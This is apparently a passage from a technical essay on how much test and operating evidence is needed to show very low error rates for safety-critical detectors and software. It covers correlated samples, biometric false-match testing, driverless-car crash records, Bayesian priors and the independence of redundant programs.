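Examples with a correlation of 0.01 cannot support a claim of 99.99 percent confidence, and a correlation of 0.1 also rules out a claim of 99.9 percent. For a detector with an error rate of 10 percent, 594 independent draws would still be enough to measure that rate to within about 2.4 percentage points.

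Taking more frames from the same 300 recordings hardly helps. At a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size cannot exceed 600, the number of recordings divided by the correlation. An effective sample size of 2,995 requires 1,513 recordings of 100 frames each, and one of 29,956 requires 15,128.

### Why the recording is the cautious unit

The formula is hard to use when a detector makes few errors, because testers can estimate ρ only by seeing whether errors fall in the same recordings. If there are no errors, every score is 0 and the estimate is zero divided by zero. A single error doesn't help either, because there is no second error to pair it with.

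Very different detectors can complete the same test without an error. One might make isolated errors at a rate below 0.01 percent. Another might fail on every frame of one recording in 200, an error rate of 0.5 percent, and still have a 22 percent chance of making no errors in 300 recordings.

Testers could measure ρ on lower-confidence outputs, where errors are common, and assume it is the same in the top band. But the few errors left at high confidence may cluster more, and they may be of a different kind, as Ewing and Green found in DNA sequencing.

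Knowing ρ is not enough to determine the upper bound. Suppose half of all wrong frames are isolated and the other half come from recordings in which every frame is wrong. The correlation is again about 0.5, but the upper bound after 30,000 frames without an error is about 0.0002 instead of 0.005, because at a higher error rate some isolated errors would probably have appeared. A zero-failure test depends on the chance of seeing no errors, which the effective sample size does not capture because it matches only the variance of the measured error rate.

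Counting whole recordings avoids the problem. A recording fails if the detector gets at least one of its frames wrong. If all recordings are equally long, the share of wrong frames cannot exceed the share of failed recordings, however the errors cluster. With no failures in 300 independent recordings, the upper bound on both shares is 1 percent. The sample sizes for a zero-failure test apply to recordings instead of frames.

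As with Patel and Jung's laser scans, counting each recording as one example can be too strict if the frames are nearly independent, or too lenient if the recordings are related. If ten recordings come from the same shift, with the same workers in the same clothes, it is safer to count the whole shift as one example. Bayesian methods offer a middle way by expressing the doubt about independence as a probability.

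Label errors cluster too. A labeller who overlooks a person in the first frame of a recording will probably overlook the same person in the next 99, so an audit should take its images from as many recordings as possible.

### Many comparisons among few people

In tests of face and fingerprint recognition, the number of related examples can grow quickly with the number of people. A false match occurs when the system decides that samples from two different people belong to the same person. To measure how often this happens, testers compare everyone with everyone else, so *G* people provide *G*(*G* − 1)/2 pairs.

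The FIDO Alliance, an industry body that certifies fingerprint and face login, asks for 245 people at its stricter levels for login devices, which gives 29,890 pairs. According to its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025), a system with no false match in these pairs meets the limit of 1 in 10,000 by the rule of three, since 3/29,890 is about 0.0001. By the same reasoning, 775 people are enough for 1 in 100,000.

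However, each of the 245 people appears in 244 pairs, and someone with a very typical face may match many others. If each person could appear only once, there would be 122 pairs. FIDO takes the rule of three from an international standard, ISO/IEC's *Biometric performance testing and reporting*. The 2019 draft lists the rule under a heading for comparisons assumed to be independent.

Fogliato, Patil and Perona (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks*, derive the variance of a false match rate when people are reused. If each person contributes one image, and *r* is the correlation between two comparisons that share a person, their formula implies an effective number of pairs of

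(*G*(*G* − 1)/2) / (1 + 2(*G* − 2)*r*)

For 245 people, the effective number of pairs is about 20,100 if *r* is 0.001, 5,100 if *r* is 0.01, and 122 if *r* is 0.5, its largest possible value. As with the recordings, testers who see no errors cannot estimate the correlation. Fogliato and colleagues therefore set a minimum for the effective number. The minimum is half the number of people for false matches, and the number of people for false non-matches, in which the system fails to recognise two images of the same person.

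That minimum applies when there are no false matches. For 245 people, the recommended 95 percent interval then extends to about 3 percent, roughly 300 times FIDO's figure. The minimum is the worst case and is probably too cautious for most systems. The true uncertainty lies between the two figures, but a test of 245 people without a false match cannot show where. In simulations with 50 people and five images of each, only the recommended interval contained the true error rate about as often as it should under all conditions. Bootstrap intervals contained it too rarely when errors were rare.

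FIDO allows for reused people only when there are errors. Its testers repeatedly draw random samples of the participants, recalculate the false match rate each time and require the upper limit of an 80 percent confidence interval to be below 1 in 10,000. If the data contain no errors, the samples don't either, and the upper limit would be zero. FIDO then uses the rule of three instead, which doesn't allow for reused people.

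NIST avoids much of this difficulty by testing far more people. NIST (2017) describes a test with about 10 billion comparisons between visa photographs of about 100,000 people. For NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019), researchers compared 442,019 photographs with 441,517 photographs of other people, for a total of 195 billion comparisons. If each photograph shows a different person, 441,517 pairs can be chosen so that nobody appears twice. If none of those pairs produced a false match, they alone would give an upper bound of about 0.000007 on the false match rate.

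When a test has too few people for this, another option is to extrapolate from the comparison scores. iTeh Standards' *Biometric performance estimation methodologies using statistical models* describes how to estimate the rate of false matches too rare to count with extreme value theory, the statistics of unusually high or low values. The estimate depends on an assumption about how the scores are distributed beyond the range of the data.

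A very large number of comparisons can also give a precise estimate of the wrong error rate. NIST found that pairing people at random understates the false match rates likely in practice, because an impostor would probably choose the identity document of someone similar. When researchers paired people of the same age, sex and country of birth, the false match rate rose more than tenfold within each country. One algorithm's threshold was meant to give a false match rate of 0.00003, but the rate between people of the same sex and country was 0.000046 for Polish faces and 0.0024 for Vietnamese faces.

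## Evidence from systems in operation

A detector in daily use processes far more images than anyone would label for a test. At 10 frames a second, the robot's camera records 864,000 frames a day, 29 times the number needed for a zero-failure test of a 99.99 percent claim. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and nobody labels them. Engineers who use past operation as evidence therefore usually count hours, miles or demands without an accident, which means they must convert a claim about single outputs into those units.

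### From errors per frame to errors per hour

Suppose the detector reports 99.99 percent confidence on every frame and is right exactly that often. An hour contains 36,000 frames, so it gets an average of 3.6 wrong per hour. If the errors are independent, each is a separate incident, and the chance of an hour without any is e^(−3.6), or 2.7 percent.

When errors cluster, the average stays at 3.6 wrong frames an hour, but there are fewer incidents. If the detector misses a crouching worker for 36 frames at a time, there is one incident every ten hours, and about 90 percent of hours contain no error. Each incident then lasts 3.6 seconds, which gives the robot much more time to hit someone than a single wrong frame does.

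Many systems also filter outputs over time. The robot might keep moving only after three "clear" frames in a row, so that one wrong frame has no effect. If errors are independent, three given frames are all wrong with probability 10⁻¹². That gives about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ incidents per hour, or one in 3,200 years, which is in the SIL 3 range. But if each wrong frame has a 50 percent chance of being followed by another, errors come in 1.8 runs an hour, and a quarter of the runs last at least three frames. The filter then lets through 0.45 incidents an hour, about 12 million times the rate for independent errors. If errors last 36 frames, the filter stops none of them. Testers therefore have to measure how long errors last to convert a per-frame rate into an hourly rate.

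### Life testing

The best-known calculation of how long a system must run to prove itself dates from 1993. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered flight control software at NASA. If a program receives *K* inputs per hour and fails on each with probability *p*, the chance that it fails within *t* hours is

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*Kt*) ≈ 1 − e^(−*Ktp*)

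Their example is a system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour flight. At 10 inputs a second, the program receives 360,000 inputs during the flight, so its probability of failing on each one can be at most 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵. An error rate of 0.0001 is 36 billion times as high.

In life testing, engineers run copies of a system under real conditions and record when they fail. A system that just meets the flight requirement has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.14 million years. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would take 114 years on average, and Butler and Finelli thought the cost of such systems rarely allowed more than ten copies. A single failure is also weak evidence. To distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a 5 percent risk of rejecting the good system and about a 1 percent risk of accepting the bad one, engineers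 would have to wait for three failures, which takes 342 years with 10,000 copies. A zero-failure test at 95 percent statistical confidence takes equally long, since it also requires three times 10¹⁰ hours of operation.

Engineers could instead repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement, which is called reliability growth modelling. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment. In one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 over six stages of repair, and the fitted line dropped about fourfold with each bug removed. If the trend continued, the program would meet the flight requirement after 23 repairs, but the 23rd bug would take 340,000 years of testing to appear. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years. Developers have even less reason to expect a steady trend from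 a neural network, because they can only retrain it.

### Functions with rare demands

Butler and Finelli found one exception. The expected test time is *RKt*/*P*, where *R* is the time needed to test one input and *P* is the permitted failure probability. A function that receives few inputs in service, but that engineers can test quickly, needs much less time. For the same flight requirement and a tenth of a second per test input, the times are:

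| Inputs in service | Expected test time |
|---|---|
| 10 per second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 per minute | 1,900 years |
| 1 per hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 per day | 1.32 years |
| 1 per month | 16 days |

They considered these figures optimistic, because slower systems usually need longer for each input and testers also have to work out whether each answer is right. Flight control software, which receives ten or more inputs a second, does not benefit from the exception.

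Emergency functions do benefit, and testing can feasibly show that they have a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ per demand. If a staged approach to the robot takes one minute, 29,956 approaches take about 500 hours, or three weeks of continuous testing. The 5,000 simulated demands on the reactor software were a test of this kind. Waiting for as many real demands would take 30,000 years at a plant that needs one emergency shutdown a year. It would take eight years with a robot that people approach ten times a day, or a month with 100 such robots.

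With ten approaches a day, the standard's limits per hour apply instead. To stay within the SIL 3 range, the detector could miss at most one approach in about 4 million. Showing this would take 12.5 million approaches without a miss, or 24 years of testing at one approach a minute.

### Using the records of existing software

Software that has run for years may already have a long enough record to need no new testing. Annex D of IEC 61508-7, an advisory part of the safety standard, describes how to judge existing software by its operating history. According to Daniels and Tudor's *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (2022), the annex's figure for SIL 4 is 300,000 demands without a failure, at 95 percent statistical confidence. This is ten times as many as a zero-failure test for 10⁻⁴ needs, because it supports 10⁻⁵, the strict end of the SIL 4 band.

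Ladkin and Littlewood wrote their paper because they found the annex sparse and sometimes misleading. Assessors had told Ladkin that many developers simply wanted to put their hours into the formula and read off a safety level. In a typical case, a client has logs of 100 million failure-free hours on an operating system and wants to use the system for a SIL 3 function, which may fail at most once in 10 million hours. The zero-failure formula requires only 30 million hours.

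That arithmetic assumes that the software is equally likely to fail in any hour, whatever happened before. Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, points out that an operating system a few microseconds from an inevitable crash is in a very different condition from one that has just started. Treating each run, from start-up to shutdown, as one demand is more plausible. If runs last 1,000 hours, the client has 100,000 demands instead of 100 million hours, and each demand is a long sequence of inputs that probably occurs only once.

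Ladkin and Littlewood conclude that the same sequences of inputs would have to occur in future use, which they consider implausible. Taken literally, this would rule out most sampling, because a random sample never includes every future input. Statistical inference requires only that past and future inputs come from the same distribution, but a client has hardly any way to show this for long sequences.

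An operating record can also be misleading unintentionally. In one example, software has a hidden maintenance mode, and the developer's staff leave maintenance sessions out of the operating history because they seem irrelevant to normal use. The client may not know the mode exists, and so cannot notice the omission.

The surroundings can also differ in ways nobody has recorded. In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that it had deliberately avoided making a program depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly. No amount of operation with GPS available would have revealed the dependence.

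The second main condition, perfect failure detection, requires detecting even the failures that other events hide. If a light barrier stops the robot just as the detector misses a worker, the log shows a successful stop, but the miss still has to count as a failure of the detector.

Software that remembers earlier inputs can meet the conditions if engineers choose the right unit of input. Ladkin and Littlewood describe a program that stores temperatures to check whether they are rising too fast. Engineers can treat the whole sequence of readings as one input. Similarly, if the robot's detector tracks people from frame to frame and resets when they leave, each approach to the robot can count as one demand.

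Daniels and Tudor think these conditions rarely hold and that the usual models make people too confident in operating history. A program with a counter that overflows could work 65,535 times in a row and be certain to fail the next time. One that mishandles 29 February could run for 35,040 hours from March 2016 and fail the next day. They also argue that running a million copies for an hour each is not equivalent to running one copy for a million hours.

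Ladkin and Littlewood's conditions exclude both programs, since one program's counter carries over from one use to the next and the other's past inputs don't include a leap day. The two sides therefore disagree less about the mathematics than about how often anyone can verify its assumptions. A detector that processes each image independently has no counter to overflow, but its past inputs can still miss seasonal changes. For example, a thousand robots can collect millions of hours in one summer without recording a worker in a winter coat.

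### Driverless cars

Road vehicles have the largest public record of this kind. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they were as safe as human drivers. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show that they matched that rate, driverless cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The corresponding distances are 3.9 million miles for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes.

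Real fleets have accidents, so Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far cars would have to drive when some deaths occur. Measuring a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20 percent takes 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same 100 cars. If a fleet's death rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, it must drive 11 billion miles to have an 80 percent chance of showing the difference.

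On a mailing list for safety engineers, Derek Jones called the 400-year figure silly, because 100,000 cars each driving an hour a day, 250 days a year, would cover the distance in 14 years. Strigini (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking whether to allow mass use in the first place, which is a different problem from judging a fleet after years on the road. He compared the decision to one in aviation, where regulators can see that most large airliners turned out to be safe but still have to decide in advance about each new type.

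Waymo reports that its taxis drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five US urban areas through June 2026, almost as far as the shortest of these tests for deaths. It compares its crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers in the same areas. The last two columns below follow from its mileage and percentages, and the upper bounds are at 95 percent statistical confidence.

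| Worst outcome of the crash | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo, per million miles | Approximate number of Waymo crashes | Upper bound for Waymo, per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | 0.67 | 183 | 0.76 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | 0.29 | 80 | 0.36 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | 0.01 | 3 | 0.03 |

The upper bound is far below the human rate for all three outcomes. Even for serious injuries, with only three crashes, it is about a seventh of the human rate. Reporting differences can't easily explain a gap this large. Waymo raises the human injury rate because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are not reported to the police, but without this adjustment Waymo's injury rate would still be about 74 percent lower than the human rate.

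The record is much less informative about deaths. If none of the crashes was fatal, the upper bound would be 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, compared with a national rate of 1.20 in 2024. A single death would raise the bound to 1.75. Waymo publishes no separate figure for deaths because it considers the mileage too small. At least one fatal crash outside these data has involved a Waymo. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026) describes a death in Dallas in August, when a car hit a man who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane. The data do not cover Dallas and ended before the crash.

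A test that allows two deaths would take about 580 million miles at the 2013 rate. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87 percent chance of passing. Waymo had driven just over 220 million miles through March, according to Quartz (2026). That is about 50 million more than three months earlier. At that pace it would reach 580 million around the end of 2027.

Comparisons of death rates also need matching units. The national rate is based on the number of people killed, but a company usually counts its vehicles in fatal crashes. For crashes of all kinds in 2022, the national rates were 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. Comparing a fleet's rate of crashed vehicles with the national rate of crashes would make the fleet look about 70 percent worse than it is.

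Results for single cities are weaker. Waymo had no serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, which its table lists as a 100 percent reduction. But it had driven only 8.6 million miles there, so the upper bound on its crash rate is 0.35 per million miles, above the human rate of 0.22. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety covered about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024. According to Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026), the study found that Waymo had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes overall but a higher rate than human drivers in Austin. Waymo's own later data show 84 percent fewer injury crashes in Austin. The two results do not contradict each other, because they cover different years and kinds of crash.

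No such calculation is possible from other companies' records. Federal rules require them to report crashes but not mileage, and Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, all Waymo employees, wrote in *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems* that they knew of no other company that had published enough data.

None of these figures is a detector's error rate, because a crash record covers the whole vehicle, including its planning, its brakes and the reactions of other drivers. A car can misclassify many frames without hitting anything, or crash despite classifying every frame correctly. At 25 miles an hour and 10 frames a second, Waymo's mileage would correspond to about 390 billion frames, more than enough to test any claim of 99.99 percent if someone had labelled them.

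### Changing software and changing roads

A car on the road today may run different software from the releases used to compile its safety record. Waymo combines crashes from all its software releases because separating them would leave too few miles for each. It notes that recent driving makes up a growing share of the total. Daniels and Tudor would restart the count after any software change unless the developers can justify keeping the old data.

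Restarting the count weakens claims about rare events the most. Suppose one software version drove the 50 million miles from April to June. If it caused no deaths, the upper bound would be 6 deaths per 100 million miles, five times the national rate. If it caused no serious injuries, the upper bound would be 0.06 per million miles, still less than a third of the human rate. The same problem affects the 100 robots. They need a month to collect 29,956 approaches, so a manufacturer that updates its software every month would replace each version just as it completed its test.

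Routes also change. Scanlon and colleagues describe an earlier study of driverless cars in San Francisco. The cars first drove in areas where human crash rates were below the county average. After the commercial launch, they spent more time in dense areas, and the expected human crash rate on their routes rose to more than 30 percent above that average. Waymo adjusts the human rates for such shifts, but its published comparison excludes freeways and has no cities with much snow, so it cannot support claims about either.

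A software update can fail to fix a fault whose errors do not show up in crash rates. Waymo issued a software recall after its cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights in Atlanta and Austin. In November 2026, the US road safety regulator NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the correction had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the date Waymo gave for fully installing the new software. The growing fleet may partly explain this, but the fault remained. Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, so these incidents did not affect its crash rates.

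### Errors that nobody records

Unnoticed failures weaken the evidence from an operating record, even if the program never changed. If people notice a share *d* of all failures, *n* demands without a recorded failure give an upper bound of about 3/(*nd*) instead of 3/*n*. Suppose only one in 50 of the detector's failures to detect a worker leads to an injury or near miss that someone reports. After 29,956 approaches with no report, the upper bound is 0.005, not 0.0001. Supporting the 99.99 percent claim would take a record 50 times as long, and if nobody knows *d*, the record supports no bound.

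The manufacturer can save the camera's images and have people label a random sample, instead of relying on accident reports. These images come from actual use, including workers and lighting that no test designer thought of. But the sample must be as large and as well labelled as any other test set.

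## Adding evidence from design and development

A zero-failure test for a target of 0.001 takes 2,995 images, whether the robot's detector comes from a team with a long record of good detectors or from a beginner. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor take the team's record into account. The assessor states how probable each possible error rate is before the test, then updates those probabilities using the test results. A strong starting belief can shorten the test considerably, but somebody has to justify it, which can take more data than it saves.

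### Starting from a belief

Statisticians call the starting probabilities the prior and the updated ones the posterior. To calculate the posterior, the assessor multiplies the prior probability of each error rate by the chance that a detector with that rate would produce the observed result, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1. If the detector makes no errors on *n* images, that chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ for an error rate *p*, so high error rates lose probability fastest.

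A uniform prior treats all error rates from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. After *n* images without an error, the posterior probability that the detector meets its target is

1 − (1 − target)ⁿ⁺¹

For a target of 0.001, this probability reaches 95 percent after 2,994 images, one fewer than in the zero-failure test. If the prior was reasonable, this is the probability that the detector meets its target, unlike the 95 percent in the zero-failure test.

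The Jeffreys prior is another standard choice for assessors who want the prior to have little influence on the result. It gives more weight than the uniform prior to error rates near 0 and near 1. With it, assessors need only about 1,920 images for the same target, over 1,000 fewer than with the uniform prior, even though both priors are meant to express ignorance. The number is lower because the Jeffreys prior starts with a 2 percent probability that the error rate is at most 0.001, compared with 0.1 percent for the uniform prior.

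One way to judge the strength of a prior is to convert it into an equivalent number of error-free images. An assessor who starts with the uniform prior and sees 999 images without an error is 63 percent sure that the detector meets the 0.001 target, and needs another 1,995 error-free images to reach 95 percent. Another assessor might already be at that 999-image stage before seeing any images, with the same beliefs, because the developers are experienced. That assessor is treating the developers' experience as equivalent to 999 error-free images.

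The number of examples an assessor needs depends on the shape of their prior as well as the average error rate they expect. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) compares three assessors who all expect an average error rate of 0.0001. Because their priors have different shapes, they start out 60, 63 and 83 percent sure that the rate is at most 0.0001. To become 95 percent sure, they need about 27,400, 20,000 and 4,800 error-free examples respectively. Few people could justify choosing one of these shapes over the others.

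### An even chance of doing as well again

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculated what an observer with no prior knowledge can conclude from a spotless record. If a program has run for a time *t*₀ without a failure, the probability that it runs for a further time *t* without one is

*t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this probability is one half, so an observer must see a billion hours without a failure before expecting an even chance of another billion. Likewise, after the robot's detector labels 2,995 images correctly, the chance that it labels the next 2,995 correctly is only about 50 percent. This is compatible with passing the test, because even a detector with half the target error rate would make 1.5 errors on average in 2,995 images.

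A stronger conclusion requires a stronger prior. In another of their examples, the observer wants to conclude that a program has a 50 percent chance of running for a million hours without a failure, but can test it for only 1,000 hours. One prior that allows this conclusion puts the chance at 45.8 percent before the test, so the test adds only about 4 percentage points. Other priors that work start even closer to 50 percent. Littlewood and Strigini admit that their version of complete ignorance is unrealistic, but a more realistic version would not close a gap of several orders of magnitude.

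### Conservative Bayesian inference, step by step

Assessors rarely have evidence for a complete prior distribution. In conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, they state only the beliefs they can defend. The result is the least favourable conclusion from any prior that fits those beliefs. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe a basic version in which the assessor states only how sure they are that the developers achieved an engineering goal stricter than the target.

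Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure that the robot detector's error rate is at most 0.0001, and wants to be 95 percent sure that it is at most 0.001. The detector gets all 830 test images right.

1. The 90 percent belongs somewhere between 0 and 0.0001, but the assessor can't say where. The least favourable place is 0.0001 itself, because a detector with that rate is the least likely in the range to pass.
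2. The other 10 percent belongs somewhere above 0.0001. The least favourable place is just above 0.001, because a detector there misses the target but has the best chance of passing among those that do.
3. A detector at 0.0001 gets 830 images right with probability 0.9999⁸³⁰, or 92.0 percent. For one just above 0.001, the probability is 43.6 percent.
4. Multiplying by the prior gives 0.9 × 0.920 = 0.828 for the good detector and 0.1 × 0.436 = 0.0436 for the bad one. The probability that the detector meets the target is 0.828 / (0.828 + 0.0436), or 95 percent.

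No prior that fits the assessor's belief gives a lower figure. The belief reduces the test from 2,995 images to 830, and the reduction depends heavily on how strong the belief is.

| Prior probability that the error rate is at most 0.0001 | Error-free images needed to be 95 percent sure of at most 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 10 percent | 5,710 |
| 50 percent | 3,270 |
| 80 percent | 1,731 |
| 90 percent | 830 |
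| 95 percent | 0 |

If the assessor's prior belief is below about 56 percent, the conservative calculation requires more images than the zero-failure test. An assessor who overstates the belief will test too few images. For example, if the evidence justifies only 50 percent and the assessor uses 90, the confidence justified after the 830 images is only 68 percent.

The assessor's prior belief must be about an error rate lower than the target. Suppose the target is 0.001, and the assessor is 90 percent sure that the rate is at most 0.001 but can say nothing more. The least favourable prior then puts 90 percent of the probability at exactly 0.001 and 10 percent just above it. Detectors with these two rates have practically the same chance of passing any test, so the assessor stays 90 percent sure however many images the detector gets right.

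A single error can reduce the probability of meeting the target to zero, because the least favourable prior then puts the 90 percent probability on a perfect detector, which the error rules out. The assessor can avoid this by ruling out a near-perfect detector in advance. If the assessor is certain that the error rate is at least one in a million images, one error raises the number of images needed from 830 to about 7,660.

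In November 2025, Salako and Muhammad extended the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*. Their solution gives the smallest probability that a program will handle its next *m* demands correctly, for beliefs about any number of ranges and tests with any number of failures. They used it to re-examine the uniform prior that Littlewood and Wright had applied to reactor software. With that prior, 4,602 demands without a failure give a 99 percent chance that the next 46 will all succeed.

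Salako and Muhammad then kept only two facts about the uniform prior, the probabilities it gives to failure rates of at most 10⁻⁶ and at most 10⁻⁴. Reaching the same conclusion from these alone takes 46,861 demands. Across three claims and three choices of the upper point, the number ranged from about 39,000 to 52,000, roughly nine to eleven times as many as before. In the 46,861 case, the least favourable prior puts nearly all its weight on a failure rate of about 0.00024. A system with that failure rate could get through much of the test and still pose a risk of failure in the next 46 demands. Most of the uniform prior's apparent strength therefore came from its smooth shape, for which nobody had offered evidence. An assessor who can justify beliefs about more ranges of the failure rate needs fewer demands, closer to the original 4,602.

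### A 5 percent doubt about independence

All these calculations assume independent draws. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests*, Salako and Zhao ask what happens if the assessor is not quite sure the draws are independent. Their example uses a target of 10⁻⁴, which British engineers set for a hardwired back-up safety system at the Sizewell B nuclear power station. The software-based main system had a target of 10⁻³.

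The model also has a second unknown, the probability that a test case fails if the previous one failed. If this equals the overall failure rate, the test cases are independent. If it is higher, failures cluster, as in the recordings that the effective sample size formula corrects for. If it is 1, a system that succeeds on the first case never fails during the test, so a system with a failure rate of 0.001 would pass a test of any length with probability 99.9 percent.

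The assessors in the example give a 5 percent probability to clustering and another 5 percent to the opposite pattern, in which failures are unusually spread out. Allowing for spread-out failures made no visible difference to the result, but allowing for clustering changed it completely, as the figures for the assessor who starts at 63 percent show. Those figures follow from Salako and Zhao's formula.

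| Error-free tests | Probability of meeting 10⁻⁴ if tests are certainly independent | Least favourable probability with a 5 percent doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63 percent | 63 percent |
| 10,000 | 86 percent | 79 percent |
| 22,000 | 96 percent | 83 percent |
| 100,000 | over 99.9 percent | 65 percent |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.9 percent | 17 percent |

With the doubt, the probability peaks at about 83 percent and then falls, so no number of error-free tests makes this assessor 95 percent sure. It falls because even a good system fails eventually. One with a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ would make ten errors on average in a million independent tests. After a million tests without any, the most plausible explanation is that the test could not reveal errors. Salako and Zhao mention that the test cases may be unusually easy, or that a faulty check on the answers may miss failures.

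In their longer study, Salako and Zhao found cases in which a few failures give more confidence than none. Isolated failures show that the test can detect errors and that the errors don't all occur together. They also warn that testing is futile for an assessor whose initial confidence is too low, because good results will eventually reduce that confidence.

The least favourable case is extreme, and evidence against it helps a great deal. If the testers can reduce the doubt from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, the same assessor reaches 95 percent confidence after about 24,000 error-free tests, compared with about 20,000 with no doubt. For the robot's detector, the testers could gather this evidence by taking images from many separate shifts and checking that the labellers catch errors planted on purpose. The model links each test only to the one before and cannot represent a software update or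 a seasonal change.

### Where a prior for a neural network could come from

Littlewood and Strigini reviewed the usual reasons for trusting a design before testing it. Engineers trust a bridge partly because they built it to carry more than its expected load, but software has no comparable measure of stress. Engineers also trust simple designs because a person can check the logic. A neural network has no such logic to check, because its behaviour depends on a very large number of learned values. Mathematical proof can show that a program matches a formal specification, but nobody has a formal specification of which images contain a person.

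Good development practice is weaker evidence than safety standards suggest. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) argue that practices for avoiding and removing bugs are evidence that a program may have no faults, rather than evidence for a particular failure rate. For a short conventional program, the possibility of perfection is valuable, because a perfect program passes every test and error-free results never count against it. Salako and Zhao's preliminary results suggest that doubts about independence matter much less when a program might be perfect. This argument can't be used for a neural network, because nobody could seriously argue that one is right on every image its camera might record.

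What remains is the record of similar products. Suppose a manufacturer has built *n* detectors by the same method and all of them achieved the engineering goal. Starting from ignorance about the method, Littlewood and Strigini put the probability that the next product also succeeds at

(*n* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

Eight successful earlier detectors give the 90 percent prior used in the worked example. But each detector counts as a success only if its error rate was at most 0.0001, and showing that takes 29,956 images. Testing all eight would therefore take nearly 240,000 images, to save 2,165. This is worthwhile only if the manufacturer ran those tests anyway, for example because each earlier detector needed its own approval.

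The new detector also has to resemble the old ones in the ways that matter. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity between software projects, and ask whether building a system that lands an aircraft automatically resembles building one that transmits the pilot's commands electronically. Similarity is at least as hard to judge for a retrained network. The assessor also cannot count the same evidence twice, so if the 90 percent rests on images that the developers used to compare versions, the test cannot include those images.

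The limit on what anyone can show depends on the system and on the evidence available about it. Littlewood and Strigini reject the idea that their work set a fixed limit, such as 10⁻⁴. For a neural network, most of the evidence is statistical, so a strong prior usually has to come from earlier labelled examples.

### Two detectors that check each other

Redundancy seems to reduce the number of labelled images needed. Suppose the robot moves only when two detectors both label an image "clear", so a person is in danger only if both miss them. If each detector errs on at most 1 percent of images and their errors are independent, both err on at most 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 of images, and the pair would reach 99.99 percent. Showing with 95 percent statistical confidence that one detector errs on at most 1 percent of images takes 299 images without an error. Showing it for both detectors together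 takes 368, and the same images can be used to test both. A direct test of the 99.99 percent claim takes 29,956.

The requirement for Sizewell B's whole protection system depends on this multiplication. Littlewood and Strigini give it as 10⁻⁷, the product of the targets for the main and back-up systems.

The multiplication is valid only if the errors are independent. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. With error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ and a correlation ρ between the errors, the rate at which both err is

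*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

For two detectors that each err 1 percent of the time, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Share of images on which both err |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0001 |
| 0.001 | 0.00011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0002 |
| 0.1 | 0.0011 |
| 0.25 | 0.0026 |
| 1 | 0.01 |

A correlation of 0.01 doubles the joint error rate, and one of 0.1 rules out even a claim of 99.9 percent. Without evidence about the correlation, the two separate tests show only that the joint error rate is at most 1 percent, the same limit as for one detector.

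### Programs that fail together

The classic test of independence used conventional programs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson reported on 27 programs that students at two universities, working separately, had written from the same specification. Each program decided from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor, and had to pass 200 random test cases before entering the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on one million further cases and compared the answers with those of a heavily tested reference program.

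Of the 27 programs, 23 were right more than 99.9 percent of the time. But at least two programs failed on the same case 1,255 times. Independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). On two cases, eight programs failed.

Some pairs were much worse than the averages suggest. One program failed on 323 cases, and another, from the other university, failed on 936, including all 323 that the first failed on. The second program was therefore useless as a check on the first. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been 0.3 cases, so multiplying the two failure rates would have understated the joint rate by a factor of about 1,000.

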